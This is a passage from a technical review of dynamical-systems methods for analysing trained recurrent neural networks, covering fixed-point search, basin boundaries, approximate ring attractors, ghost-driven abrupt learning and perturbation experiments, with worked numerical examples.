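They proved that one type of bifurcation, in which a stable point moves off to infinity as one of its eigenvalues approaches 1, always makes the gradient explode. For example, the map $z \to az + 1$ has a stable point at $1/(1-a)$, and the sensitivity of that point to $a$ is $1/(1-a)^2$. Raising $a$ from 0.9 to 0.99 moves the point from 10 to 100 and increases its sensitivity from 100 to 10,000.

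According to a second theorem, gradients vanish when a stable point disappears at the border between two regions. The one-unit example above fits this only partly. As $h$ approaches zero, the stable point at $2h$ becomes insensitive to both slopes, but its sensitivity to $h$ remains 2 until the collision, so the gradient with respect to the bias need not vanish.

For a test on real data, they trained a network with about a million regions to reproduce the voltage of a rodent cortical neuron. The network represented the neuron's spikes as a stable cycle of 39 steps. The loss jumped several times during training, and they used SCYFI to trace one jump to a bifurcation of the first type. The network produced realistic spikes just before the bifurcation, but then its state diverged towards minus infinity and it lost what it had learned.

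The same analysis suggests how to prevent such jumps. In *generalized teacher forcing*, training replaces each state with a weighted average of the data, with weight $\alpha$, and the network's own prediction, with weight $1-\alpha$. In the map above, this multiplies the slope by $1-\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the effective slope stays below 1 until $a$ reaches about 1.11. Eisenmann and colleagues proved that a large enough $\alpha$ rules out this type of bifurcation during training. In a ten-unit example, the loss fell smoothly with $\alpha = 0.1$ and jumped repeatedly without teacher forcing. Other bifurcations remain possible, and the proof doesn't show that the method helps a network learn every task.

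### Tracing a boundary back from its saddle

Even a complete list of fixed points doesn't show which basin a given state belongs to. The boundary between two basins usually consists of the states that flow into a saddle. These states form the saddle's *stable manifold*. Its *unstable manifold* consists of the states that lead back to the saddle when time runs in reverse. The stable manifold is flat close to the saddle, where it contains the directions of the decaying modes, but it can bend farther away.

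Eisenmann, Brändle and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs*, trace the basin boundary through the regions of a piecewise-linear network. They use SCYFI to find a saddle and start with the flat piece of the boundary given by the saddle's decaying modes. They then sample points on this piece, run the network backwards until the points enter neighbouring regions, and fit a flat or curved piece to the points in each region. Repeating this extends the boundary across state space.

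A two-unit network makes the procedure concrete:

$$x \to 2x + \max(0,y), \qquad y \to 0.5y - 0.5 .$$

Its saddle is at $(0,-1)$. Over time, $x$ goes to plus infinity on one side of the boundary and to minus infinity on the other. For $y \le 0$, the first equation is $x \to 2x$, so the boundary is the vertical line $x = 0$. A state with $y$ between 0 and 1 reaches that line in one step if $2x + y = 0$, so there the boundary is $x = -0.5y$. Another step backwards gives $x = 0.125 - 0.625y$ for $y$ between 1 and 3.

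The boundary bends at $y = 1$, inside a linear region, because states with $y > 1$ take an extra step to cross into the region below. The published procedure stores one piece per region, so it can only approximate such a boundary. Eisenmann and colleagues therefore also check their results by running the network from sampled points. Their examples scored between 0.76 and 0.97 on a quality measure whose ideal value is 1.

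Running a network backwards requires each state to have only one possible predecessor. For example, the map $z \to |z|$ sends both $-1$ and $1$ to 1, so it cannot be inverted. To avoid this, Eisenmann and colleagues add a penalty during training that keeps the determinants of the Jacobians positive. Applying it to 1% of the regions was enough to make almost the whole map invertible. Invertibility is a more natural assumption for a network that imitates a physical flow, where each state has a unique past, than for one trained to make decisions. An existing network may not be invertible.

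They applied the method to several trained networks:

- In a 15-unit network that made a choice between two options, the two attractors were about equally far from the boundary (0.34 and 0.32), so neither choice was much easier to disturb.
- In a 25-unit model of a recorded neuron, the resting state was 1.2 from the boundary and the spiking cycle was at least 2.3 from it. A smaller push could therefore start the spikes than stop them.
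- In a network trained on the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos, the manifolds of a saddle closely matched those of the original equations, although the training data came only from the chaotic attractor.

Crossings between manifolds can also prove that a network is chaotic. Chaos follows if a saddle's stable and unstable manifolds cross at some other state, whose trajectory then leads to the saddle both forwards and backwards in time. A network fitted to human heart recordings had a similar crossing between the manifolds of two saddles. This establishes chaos in the fitted network, but it is weaker evidence that the heart is chaotic.

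Chaos can also fold a boundary into infinitely fine layers, which no collection of flat and curved pieces can represent. The algorithm can't trace a boundary if SCYFI has missed its saddle. In the worst case, the computation it needs doubles with each additional ReLU unit, though trained networks tend to use only a small share of their linear regions.

### Learning a function that is zero on the boundary

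Most trained networks are not piecewise-linear, and a boundary may have no fixed point on it at all. In *Finding separatrices of dynamical flows with Deep Koopman Eigenfunctions*, Dabholkar and Barak avoid both difficulties by training a second network to compute a number $\psi$ for every state. This number should grow exponentially along every trajectory,

$$\psi(x(t)) = \psi(x(0))\,e^{\lambda t}, \qquad \lambda > 0 .$$

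Such a function is a *Koopman eigenfunction*. A state on the boundary never leaves it. If $\psi$ is smooth there and the boundary contains a saddle, the state approaches the saddle and $\psi$ approaches a finite value. A nonzero $\psi$ would instead grow forever, so $\psi$ must be zero everywhere on the boundary. Off the boundary, $\psi$ grows without limit as the state approaches an attractor.

The flow $\dot x = x - x^3$ has attractors at $-1$ and $1$, with a boundary at 0. Dabholkar and Barak give the solution for $\lambda = 1$,

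$$\psi(x) = \frac{x}{\sqrt{|1 - x^2|}} .$$

Differentiating $\psi$ for $x$ between $-1$ and $1$ gives $\psi'(x) = (1-x^2)^{-3/2}$, and multiplying this by the velocity $x(1-x^2)$ gives $x(1-x^2)^{-1/2}$, which is $\psi$ again. So $\psi$ grows at the required rate, and it is zero only at $x = 0$. Since $\psi(0.1) = 0.10$ and $\psi(0.8) = 1.33$, the state takes $\ln(1.33/0.10)$, or about 2.6 time units, to move from 0.1 to 0.8.

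In a larger system, the second network learns $\psi$ by reducing the error in

$$\nabla\psi(x) \cdot f(x) = \lambda\,\psi(x)$$

at many sampled states, where $f$ is the velocity. A function that is zero everywhere also satisfies this equation. To prevent that solution, training divides the error by the error that results when the two sides of the equation use different, randomly matched states.

Two other misleading solutions remain. The first arises because the equation still holds when $\psi$ is multiplied by a different constant in each basin. In the example, a function that equals $\psi$ for positive $x$ and zero for negative $x$ satisfies the equation but marks a whole basin as boundary. Dabholkar and Barak add a penalty that pushes the average of $\psi$ towards zero, which favours functions with opposite signs in the two basins.

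The second problem arises when there are several boundaries. Two independent copies of the example, with states $x$ and $y$, have four attractors and boundaries at $x = 0$ and $y = 0$. The function $\psi(x)$ satisfies the equation for the combined system but does not capture the boundary at $y = 0$. They therefore train several functions, each on states around different boundary points, and combine them. They find these points by drawing a line between two attractors and repeatedly halving the interval in which the outcome changes.

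Their largest test used a 64-unit network that stores one bit. They drew random curves between its two attractors, so each curve had to cross the boundary. They found the true crossing by running the network from 100 points along each curve, and the learned function predicted it closely. They also recovered a boundary formed by an unstable limit cycle in a system with no fixed points, where a search for slow points would not have helped. The trained function can help find the smallest perturbation that moves a network across a boundary.

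The 64-unit test is good evidence that the method works in many dimensions, but that network had only two basins. The trained network used to show several boundaries had four attractors but only three units. No theorem connects the remaining error in the equation to the error in the boundary's location. The method also needs the network's velocity at any state, which brain recordings do not provide.

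### Fitting the slow motion

The remaining gap is the motion between fixed points. Linearization describes it only nearby, but a slow mode often belongs to a curved surface that extends much farther. Take the flow

$$\dot x = -0.1x, \qquad \dot y = -y + x^2 .$$

Linearizing at the origin gives a slow mode along the line $y = 0$, but in the full system the $x^2$ term pushes states off that line. States do stay on a curve of the form $y = cx^2$ for one value of $c$. Differentiating the curve gives $\dot y = 2cx\dot x = -0.2cx^2$, while the second equation gives $\dot y = (1-c)x^2$, and the two agree when $c = 1.25$. Other states quickly approach this curve and then drift along it towards the origin. At $x = 1$, the linear approximation $y = 0$ is off by 1.25.

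The smoothest surface of this kind is a *spectral submanifold*. Marraffa and colleagues fit such surfaces to simulated trajectories. They start from a known fixed point, choose its slowest or growing modes, and fit one polynomial to the shape of the surface and another to the motion along it.

The theory requires that the chosen modes do not *resonate* with the others, meaning that no sum of slow rates equals a faster rate. If the slow rate in the example were $-0.5$ instead of $-0.1$, the sum $-0.5-0.5$ would equal the faster rate, $-1$. The two expressions for $\dot y$ would then be $-cx^2$ and $(1-c)x^2$, which no value of $c$ makes equal, so the surface would not exist as a smooth polynomial.

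With this method they reduced three trained networks to one or two equations:

| Network | Equations | What the reduced model showed |
|---|---|---|
| Context task, 100 units | 1 | Two attractors with an unstable point between them while evidence is on |
| Sine waves, 100 units | 2 | A limit cycle at 1.92 Hz, against 1.91 Hz in the full network |
| Remembering a direction, 256 units | 2 | A closed loop containing one stable and one unstable point |

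The sine-wave model contains the loop, so it also accounts for the size of the wave, which the eigenvalue alone could not. It predicted individual trajectories less accurately, with a normalized error of about 0.5, compared with 0.03 for the context network.

The third result changes the interpretation of the "ring attractor" in a network from Driscoll and colleagues' study. The state drifts slowly around the ring towards the single stable point, so the ring isn't a continuous set of fixed points. Such a loop survives small changes to the weights, which a continuous ring of fixed points generally does not.

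These reductions are much easier to study than hundreds of equations, and the method works for smooth networks of any size. But the fitted polynomials are approximations, and the analyst chooses their order and the number of modes to keep. A polynomial fitted to one set of trajectories can be badly wrong outside the part of state space those trajectories cover.

### Choosing a method

The table compares these methods with the original search.

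| Method | What it assumes | What it guarantees | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimizing speed | Known velocity at any state | No guarantee of completeness | Many starting states |
| Exact low-rank search | ReLU-type units and low rank | Every fixed point | Up to about $N^R$ linear systems |
| SCYFI | ReLU-type units | Exact points, but perhaps not all of them | Usually few regions, with no general limit |
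| Manifold tracing | ReLU-type units, an invertible map and known saddles | An exact boundary only near the saddle | Up to $2^P$ regions for $P$ ReLU units |
| Koopman function | Known velocity at any state, and points on the boundary for sampling | No guarantee about the boundary's location | Training one or more extra networks |
| Spectral reduction | A known fixed point and no resonance | A slow surface exists, but the fit is approximate | Simulations and a fit for each range of inputs |

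Methods that calculate fixed points exactly do not apply to tanh networks or GRUs, which leaves a numerical search, a Koopman function or a fitted slow surface. One could replace the units with ReLUs, but the 2019 comparison of thousands of networks found that the activation function affects the geometry of the solution, so an analysis of the new network might not apply to the original. An easier check, which works with all of these methods, is to start the network just on either side of a predicted boundary and see whether it ends in different attractors.

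## 2024–2025: remembering a continuous quantity without a perfect attractor

The drifting ring that Marraffa and colleagues found is an example of what neuroscientists call the *fine-tuning problem*. A line or ring attractor works only if feedback cancels decay exactly, and almost any change in the weights upsets that balance. The problem goes back to Sebastian Seung's 1996 model of how the brain keeps the eyes still, in which a recurrent network stores eye position on an approximate line attractor.

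A single unit is enough to show how precise the tuning must be. Suppose that it excites itself with weight $w$ and loses activity with time constant $\tau$:

$$\dot x = \frac{(w-1)\,x}{\tau} .$$

If $w$ is exactly 1, the unit keeps any value forever. Otherwise the value grows or decays with time constant $\tau/|1-w|$. With $\tau$ at 100 milliseconds, this time constant reaches 10 seconds only if $w$ is within 1% of 1. At $w = 0.99$, the unit still loses 63% of its stored value in 10 seconds. For it to lose no more than a tenth, $w$ must be within about 0.1% of 1. Synapses in a living brain fluctuate spontaneously and change with learning, so they seem unlikely to stay so well tuned.

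Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, argue that a network can remember a continuous quantity without a perfect attractor. A small change in the weights destroys the continuum of fixed points but leaves a slow manifold in nearly the same place, which can still hold the memory for a limited time.

### What a small change leaves behind

Their simplest example has two units that inhibit each other. With $c$ as the strength of the inhibition, the network is

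$$\dot x_1 = -x_1 + \max(0,\, 1 - c\,x_2), \qquad \dot x_2 = -x_2 + \max(0,\, 1 - c\,x_1) .$$

When $c = 1$, every state with $x_1 + x_2 = 1$ and no negative activity is a fixed point. Displacements off this line decay at rate 2, while displacements along it persist. The network can therefore store a number between $-1$ and $1$ as the difference $d = x_1 - x_2$. For other values of $c$, the difference obeys $\dot d = (c-1)\,d$ as long as both units receive positive input. The table shows what happens to a stored value of 0.50.

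| Inhibition | Fixed points | After 10 time units | After 1,000 time units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% too weak | One attractor in the middle | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| Exact | The whole line | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1% too strong | An attractor at each end, a saddle between them | 0.55 | 1.00 |

After 10 time units, all three networks still hold roughly the right value. After 1,000, the network with weak inhibition has lost it, and the one with strong inhibition has kept only its sign. Ságodi and colleagues also considered small random changes to all four weights. These changes produce a single attractor with probability 3/4 and two attractors with a saddle between them with probability 1/4, so the probability of getting another perfect line is zero.

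### Normal hyperbolicity

An attracting surface is *normally hyperbolic* if the state moves towards it much faster than along it, everywhere on the surface. The two-unit network with 1% too much inhibition easily meets this condition, since its state approaches the line about 200 times as fast as it drifts along it.

The fixed points on a perfect line attractor are not hyperbolic, but normal hyperbolicity concerns only the directions that lead off the line. The line as a whole can therefore be robust even though its individual fixed points are not.

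A small change in the weights adds a small velocity at every state. Contraction opposes the part of this velocity that points off the surface, and the two balance a short distance away. For example, 1% too much inhibition pushes the sum $x_1 + x_2$ down at a speed of 0.01, while contraction restores it at a rate of 2. They balance $0.01/2 = 0.005$ below the old value, so the line, except at its ends, moves from a sum of 1 to a sum of 0.995. Nothing opposes the part of the added velocity that points along the line, so the state drifts in that direction.

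Fenichel's theorem, which Ságodi and colleagues apply to memory, generalizes this argument. It applies to a bounded, normally hyperbolic surface in a smooth flow when the change to the flow is small enough in both the velocities and their derivatives. A surface of the same overall shape then remains, and its distance from the original is at most proportional to the size of the change. The new surface still attracts nearby states, and trajectories on it can leave only through an edge. The two-unit network is not smooth, but an extension of the theorem covers it because the network's line attracts every state. The theorem does not specify how small the change must be in a particular network.

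When a ring loses its continuum of fixed points, the state must either keep moving around the ring or come to rest on it, because a ring has no edge. If the velocity never changes direction along the ring, the state circles slowly forever. If the direction does change, it changes an even number of times, which gives alternating attractors and saddles. Marraffa and colleagues found the smallest case, a loop with one stable and one unstable point.

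Ságodi and colleagues checked this on published models of how animals keep track of direction. One was a model of the fruit fly's heading system, which they simulated with six neurons. Random changes to its weights broke the ring into 2 to 12 fixed points. The number of fixed points depended on which weights changed and in what proportion, but not on the size of the change, over a range of sizes. A slow cycle appeared only for changes that a random draw would practically never produce.

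### From drift speed to memory error

The fastest drift anywhere on the manifold limits how quickly a memory can go wrong. If that speed is $v_{\max}$, no state can move farther than $v_{\max}\,t$ in time $t$, so

$$\text{average error after time } t \;\le\; v_{\max}\, t .$$

In the network with 1% too much inhibition, $d$ changes by at most 0.01 per time unit. The bound on the average error is therefore 0.1 after 10 time units, and the actual average over all stored values is about half that. After 200 time units the bound reaches 2, the full range of $d$, so it no longer limits the error.

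Over longer times, the error depends on where the drift ends. If a ring has eight evenly spaced attractors with saddles halfway between them, every stored angle eventually moves to the nearest attractor, so the error never exceeds 22.5° and averages 11.25°. Such a ring retains three bits of information indefinitely. On a slow cycle, the angle keeps drifting, so a fixed readout will eventually be wrong by as much as 180°.

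Ságodi and colleagues also prove a converse. If the fastest drift on a slow manifold is $v_{\max}$, subtracting the drift changes the velocities by at most $v_{\max}$ and turns the manifold into a perfect continuous attractor. Drift speed is therefore a natural measure of how far a network is from the ideal. But the correction is a change to the flow, and there may be no setting of the network's weights that produces it.

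### Slow rings in trained networks

The theorem describes what lies near a perfect attractor but does not establish that training finds solutions there, so Ságodi and colleagues trained networks on two tasks that require remembering an angle. In one, the network received an angular velocity for 256 steps and had to output the total angle turned. In the other, it received the position of a target on a circle and had to output the target's direction after a delay of 50 to 400 steps. They used LSTMs, GRUs and vanilla networks with one of three activation functions, each in three sizes. They trained ten networks for each combination, adding noise to the state.

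To find the slow manifold, they ran each network without noise for 16 times the length of a trial and kept the parts of each trajectory where the speed was below a thousandth of its maximum. They then fitted a closed curve to the points that the output layer mapped closest to the circle of correct answers. Fixed points lay where the drift along this curve reversed direction.

Most solutions were rings of alternating attractors and saddles, and the number of fixed points varied widely. A few networks instead had stable limit cycles on a slow torus, a doughnut-shaped surface around a ring that repelled the state. When a network had to track two angles at once, the slow manifold was a torus, as the theory predicts.

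The fitting procedure was almost certain to return a closed curve, so the curve alone is weak evidence for a ring. Long simulations provide better evidence, since they ended at the attractors identified from reversals of drift. In two example networks, the Jacobians along the ring also had one eigenvalue near zero and a clear gap before the next. The method failed on some networks, mostly those that had not learned the task well, and Ságodi and colleagues left poorly performing networks out of their error analysis.

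Among the networks that had learned to integrate angular velocity, the memory error at 256 steps stayed within the bound set by the fastest drift. But networks with similar errors at 256 steps could differ greatly in the long run, when the average error was roughly inversely proportional to the number of fixed points. A user who needs a longer memory than the network was trained for should therefore examine the drift or test the longer delay directly.

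### Naming the time scale

Such a network is a continuous attractor over the length of a trial but a set of discrete attractors if it runs forever. Any claim about which kind it is therefore has to include a duration, and should also include a tolerance, as in "the network keeps the angle to within 5° for 256 steps". Ságodi and colleagues suggest that if working memory lasts for tens of seconds, drift that takes 1,000 seconds or more has no practical effect on behaviour.

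This also changes when two networks count as having the same solution. The 2019 comparison of flip-flop networks had to discard those with an unusual number of fixed points. Ságodi and colleagues would class a ring with 8 fixed points and a ring with 12 as the same approximate attractor for remembering an angle. That is reasonable for short delays, but networks with these two rings would make different errors after long ones.

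Marraffa and colleagues use a similar persistence under changes in input. In their context-task network, the slow manifold deformed smoothly as the relevant evidence changed from negative to positive, while the number of fixed points on it changed. A description of the manifold therefore covers the whole range of evidence, unlike a list of fixed points, which applies to one value at a time.

Calling a slow ring an approximate attractor makes the continuous-attractor hypothesis harder to refute. Ságodi and colleagues point out that slow changes in brain activity during a delay don't necessarily contradict a continuous attractor. Unless researchers state in advance how much drift would contradict one, they can make almost any slow change fit the hypothesis.

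### Large changes, noise and other limits

The manifold can persist without providing a useful memory. If the inhibition in the two-unit network doubles, a path still runs from the saddle to each attractor, but the difference $d$ grows at rate 1, so a stored value lasts about one time unit. Ságodi and colleagues added random matrices of increasing size to the weights of a larger ring model. The ring stayed close to its original position, but the amount of information it could hold indefinitely fell.

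A large enough disturbance can also destroy the ring itself. One model, a rank-two network, has a perfect ring only when it is infinitely large. Having finitely many units acts like a disturbance that grows as the network shrinks. Networks of moderate size kept a ring with a few attractors, but in very small ones only the plane that had contained the ring remained.

Slow points arranged in a ring may also fail to attract the state from every direction. Ságodi and colleagues built ten-unit networks by choosing three fixed points on a ring and solving for weights that produce them. The state returned to the ring after a push of 0.01 within the ring's plane, but it typically moved away for good after a push of only 0.00001 out of that plane. Normal hyperbolicity has to hold along the whole ring, so checking a few points is not enough.

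The bound on memory error also leaves out noise. On a perfect ring attractor, noise moves the state along the ring and nothing brings it back. The typical error grows with the square root of the number of steps, so random steps of half a degree produce an error of about 8° after 256 steps. An imperfect ring with a few attractors can therefore be a better memory, because it resists small random steps near each attractor, although it also pulls other values towards them.

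### Drift towards common colours

Ye, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of the post-delay epochs on working memory error reduction*, studied networks that benefit from this trade-off. Each network had 256 recurrent units and had to remember a colour, represented as an angle on a colour wheel, for up to one second despite noise. They first trained the networks on all colours equally. They then retrained some with four colours (at 40°, 130°, 220° and 310°) appearing much more often than the rest, and continued training others as before.

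During the delay, the network's state lay close to a ring of attractors and saddles. In the networks retrained on four common colours, the attractors clustered near those colours. When Ye and colleagues tested these networks with evenly distributed colours, the answers still clustered around the common ones, and this bias was stronger after longer delays. People show a similar bias in experiments. The drift is therefore partly an adaptation to the colours that were common in training, not only a failure to form a perfect ring attractor.

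Drift on the ring does not determine the error by itself, because the network still has to turn its final state into an answer. Let $\theta$ be the state's angle on the ring and $\varphi$ the colour that the network reports. For a common colour whose correct angle is $\theta_c$, Ye and colleagues approximate the average squared error as

$$\left(\frac{d\varphi}{d\theta}\right)^{2} \Big[\, \text{variance of } \theta + (\text{mean of } \theta - \theta_c)^2 \,\Big] .$$

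If one degree of colour takes up two degrees of the ring, 6° of drift causes an error of only 3°. The retrained networks gave common colours more room on the ring in this way. To test whether this mattered, Ye and colleagues took states from one network at the end of the delay and used another network to produce the answer. Errors for common colours were smaller when the second network had been retrained on those colours, whichever kind of network had stored the colour. Across 50 networks in each condition, the formula matched the measured errors well, but less well when the calculation left out the extra room. A bound on memory error therefore has to measure drift by its effect on the output.

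### Ghosts and sudden learning

Remembering requires a network's state to move slowly, but waiting for a set time also requires it to move at the right speed. In *Ghost mechanism*, Dinc, Cirakman and colleagues (2025) argue that this added requirement helps explain *abrupt learning*, in which a network's error stays high for a long time during training and then falls suddenly.

Their account relies on ghosts, the places where a state slows down without stopping, as in Sussillo and Barak's two-variable example. They reserve the word for slow points at which every mode except the slow one decays, so that the state funnels into a single path. Near such a point, the motion along the path reduces to

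$$\dot\kappa = r + \kappa^2 .$$

Here too, two fixed points merge at $r = 0$ and leave a ghost when $r$ is slightly above zero. A state that starts at $\kappa = 0$ follows $\kappa(t) = \sqrt r\,\tan(\sqrt r\,t)$ and diverges at time $\pi/(2\sqrt r)$.

Dinc and colleagues trained this one-parameter model to output 0 until time $T$ and 1 from then until $2T$. In the simplest version, the output switches when the state escapes, so the ideal value is $r^* = \pi^2/(4T^2)$. The table shows the error at different values of $r$, as a fraction of the error when the output never switches.

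| $r/r^*$ | Time of the switch | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $0.10\,T$ | 0.90 |
| 10 | $0.32\,T$ | 0.68 |
| 2 | $0.71\,T$ | 0.29 |
| 1 | $T$ | 0 |
| ¼ or less | Not before the trial ends | 1 |

The gradient is proportional to $r^{-3/2}$ above the ideal value, so it is about 32 times as large near $r^*$ as at $10r^*$. Training is therefore slow at first and speeds up as the ghost forms. When training started from $10r^*$ with $T = 100$, the error fell abruptly after about 1,500 steps. The network never crossed a bifurcation, because $r$ stayed positive throughout. A sudden drop in the error therefore does not necessarily mean that a bifurcation occurred, although Doya's explanation still applies to other cases.

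The steep gradient can also ruin what the network has learned. Below $r^*/4$, the output stays at 0 for the whole trial, and a small change in $r$ makes no difference to the error. The gradient is then zero and training stops. Dinc and colleagues call this a *no-learning zone*. Near the ideal value the gradient has size $2T^3/\pi^2$, so a single step can carry $r$ from $r^*$ into this zone if the learning rate is at least

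$$\alpha^* = \frac{3\pi^4}{32\,T^5} .$$

Doubling the delay lowers this limit by a factor of 32, or 16 if one averages the error over the trial instead of summing it, so in this sense the fine-tuning problem returns during training.

Rank-one networks with 100 units behaved much like the model. At a low learning rate, they formed a ghost as the error dropped, while the number of fixed points stayed the same. Of 100 networks trained at a high rate, 74 learned the task at some point, but 48 ended up in a no-learning zone. Dinc and colleagues got these networks learning again by making the output switch less sharply between 0 and 1, which restored a small gradient. The same change raised the accuracy of networks with unrestricted weights that had to remember a cue, but making their output too gradual kept them from learning well in the long run.

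The evidence is more mixed for other tasks and networks. A rank-two network that had to remember which of two cues it had received improved in two jumps. During the first jump, two attractors appeared at a bifurcation, and during the second, a ghost appeared for each cue. In a network with unrestricted weights trained on the same task, the largest drop in error coincided with the appearance of two new fixed points, and a ghost appeared only later, as training refined the timing. On the original waiting task, networks with unrestricted weights tolerated learning rates nearly 100 times as high as rank-one networks did. Ghosts are a well-supported explanation of sudden learning in the model and in rank-one networks, and one of several mechanisms in larger networks.

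## 2013–2026: how perturbation experiments on trained networks are designed

A fixed-point analysis is a hypothesis about how a network works. The search for fixed points may have missed a saddle or found one that plays no part in the task, and a Jacobian describes only the response to small displacements. Ordinary trials test the hypothesis weakly because different mechanisms can produce similar activity. Pagan and colleagues built networks that select evidence in different ways, and all of them produced similar average trajectories. A stronger test is to perturb the network's state and check whether it responds as the analysis predicts.

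The state of an artificial network is easy to perturb. The experimenter stops a run, adds a vector to the state and continues with the same weights, inputs and random noise. A second run without the added vector is the baseline, so any difference between the two runs is an effect of the perturbation.

### Grading a pulse up to a saddle

In Sussillo and Barak's account of their three-bit memory network, an input pulse flips a bit by carrying the state past a saddle. If so, a pulse of intermediate strength should leave the state almost motionless near the saddle. They tested this on the transition from the memory $(-1,-1,-1)$ to $(1,-1,-1)$ by raising the strength of the first input's pulse in small steps from 0 to its normal value of 1. As the pulse got stronger, the state came closer to the saddle, until a strong enough pulse made it cross to the other memory.

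Two features of the design make the result easy to interpret. Because the input returned to zero after each pulse, the fixed points found with zero input still applied. The pulses were weaker versions of one the network normally receives, so they were unlikely to push the network into an unusual state. But the test covered only one of the 24 transitions, so it is direct evidence for the role of only one saddle.

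The saddle's growing mode also predicts how long the state should stay near the saddle. In the one-unit network with $w = 1.1$, the unstable point at 0 has eigenvalue 1.1 and separates the two attractors. If a push from the lower attractor leaves the state at 0.1, it passes 0.25 after 11 steps. From 0.01 it takes 36 steps, and from 0.001 it takes 60. Starting ten times closer to 0 adds about $\ln 10/\ln 1.1 = 24$ steps. In a larger network, one could measure the delay at several pulse strengths close to the threshold and check whether it lengthens at the rate the saddle's eigenvalue predicts.

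### Pushing along one mode

If the state of a map is at a fixed point and the experimenter adds a small multiple of an eigenvector with a real eigenvalue $\lambda$, the eigenvalue predicts that a fraction $\lambda^k$ of the push will remain after $k$ steps.

| Eigenvalue | After 2 steps | After 20 steps | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 81% | 12% | practically 0% |
| 0.99 | 98% | 82% | 13% |
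| 0.999 | 99.8% | 98% | 82% |

Tracking a perturbation for 20 steps is enough to distinguish an eigenvalue of 0.9 from one of 0.99, but reliably distinguishing 0.99 from 0.999 takes closer to 200. Multiplying the displacement by a mode's left eigenvector isolates the component along that mode, because the product is zero for all the other modes.

A push is too large for the linear approximation if halving it doesn't halve the displacement at every step, or if reversing it doesn't reverse the displacement. At a slow point, a push can also be too small, because Sussillo and Barak's criterion for linearization requires the linear term to exceed the velocity at the point itself. For example, if the state of a continuous-time network drifts at a speed of 0.001 and the mode has eigenvalue $-0.01$, the push has to be larger than $0.001/0.01 = 0.1$. Subtracting a baseline run that starts at the slow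 point removes most of the drift and makes smaller pushes usable.

Such tests could check conclusions that rest on eigenvalues alone. Abulikemu and colleagues, for instance, compared the stability of memories in their brain-based networks by calculating eigenvalues at slow points. They started from 1,000 states in each of two memory periods and held the input at the value used as the wait signal. Perturbing the network's state during those periods would show directly whether the networks with smaller leading eigenvalues recover faster.

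### Pushes that grow before they decay

A push can grow at first even when every mode decays. Consider the map with the Jacobian

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 2 \\ 0 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.8, so the fixed point is stable. The table shows the length of the displacement after two different pushes of length 1.

| Steps after the push | Push along $(1,0)$ | Push along $(0,1)$ |
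|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 2.15 |
| 6 | 0.53 | 5.39 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 2.20 |
| 30 | 0.04 | 0.82 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

The push along $(0,1)$ grows more than fivefold in six steps and takes 29 steps to fall below its original size. An experimenter who stopped after six steps could easily mistake the stable fixed point for an unstable one.

This *transient growth* happens because the matrix is non-normal. Its two modes, $(1,0)$ and $(-20,1)$, point in nearly opposite directions, and the push is the sum of two much larger displacements along them:

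$$(0,1) = 20\,(1,0) + (-20,1).$$

At first, these displacements almost cancel. The one along $(-20,1)$ decays faster, so their sum grows, then shrinks as the other decays too. If the matrix were symmetric with the same eigenvalues, its modes would be perpendicular and every push would shrink by at least 10% per step.

The experimenter can calculate the largest singular value of $J^k$, which is the greatest factor by which a small push can grow in $k$ steps. For this matrix it is 2.3 after one step, even though both eigenvalues are below 1. Repeating the experiment with half the push also helps distinguish transient growth from instability. If the growth is transient, the displacement peaks at half the height after the same number of steps. At an unstable point with another attractor nearby, the state typically ends up in the same place as before but takes longer to get there.

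Long detours also occur in trained networks. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) studies networks that choose an agent's actions in mazes and video games. The researchers let each network settle into its usual behaviour, then added a random vector to its state without changing the weights or the environment. In the games Bossfight and Bigfish, the state sometimes wandered for a long time before it approached a stable pattern. The researchers attribute this partly to the games, which require constant reactions to enemies and other moving objects. A long detour is therefore not enough to establish that a network's Jacobian is non-normal.

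### Along the slow manifold and off it

If a network stores a value on a slow manifold, a push off the manifold should disappear quickly, while a push along it should remain and change the stored value. In the two-unit network from the previous section, with 1% too much inhibition, a small push off the line shrinks to about 2% of its size within two time units, while one along the line grows by 2%. After 100 time units, the push along the line has almost tripled, so the prediction has to specify when to measure the displacement.

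To decay fully, a push off the manifold also has to lie along the decaying modes, which may not be at right angles to the manifold. With the motion-context matrix from the selection-vector example, a push of $(0,1)$, which is perpendicular to the line, permanently shifts the state by 1 along it, while a push of $(1,-1)$, which is not perpendicular, disappears in one step. An experimenter who assumed that every perpendicular push should vanish would wrongly reject the line attractor.

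These tests can distinguish networks that perform the same task with different structures. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) describes a way to change a trained network's weights while barely affecting its training error. Starting from five networks with a three-bit memory, the researchers found that the networks' eight fixed points could be replaced by a continuous manifold with eight regions, one for each memory. They measured how much of the output each network retained without input and how much it recovered after a push to its state. The state should recover fully from small pushes if the network has eight separate attractors, but part of the displacement can remain on a continuous manifold. The output may still be correct if the state stays in the right region.

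### Changing the weights

Adding noise to the weights creates a new dynamical system, whereas pushing the state tests whether the existing system returns to where it was. Hyperbolic fixed points should persist if the change in the weights is small enough. A line or sheet of fixed points should break up but leave a slow manifold nearby.

Sussillo and Barak tested this on their 100-unit network that averages the last two pulses. They added independent, zero-mean noise to the recurrent weights, measured the output error at many noise levels, and examined in detail one network whose noise had a standard deviation of 0.006. Its mean squared error was still below 0.01, or a typical error of less than 0.1 for pulses between $-1$ and $1$. The sheet of slow points survived, but the state drifted along it faster, which was the main fault in the output. A new fixed point also appeared away from the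 sheet.

By a rough calculation, this much noise would typically shift the eigenvalues of the two slow modes by up to about 0.006 if the network's Jacobian were symmetric. Over 30 time units, about the length of the trial that Sussillo and Barak plotted, a shift of that size would change a stored value by a factor of up to $e^{0.18}$, or about 20%. In a non-normal network, the shift could be larger.

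The standard deviation alone is a poor way to compare noise between networks of different sizes, because random noise with standard deviation $\eta$ in an $N$-by-$N$ matrix can stretch a vector by a factor of about $2\eta\sqrt N$. With $\eta = 0.006$, this factor is 0.12 for 100 units and 0.38 for 1,000 units.

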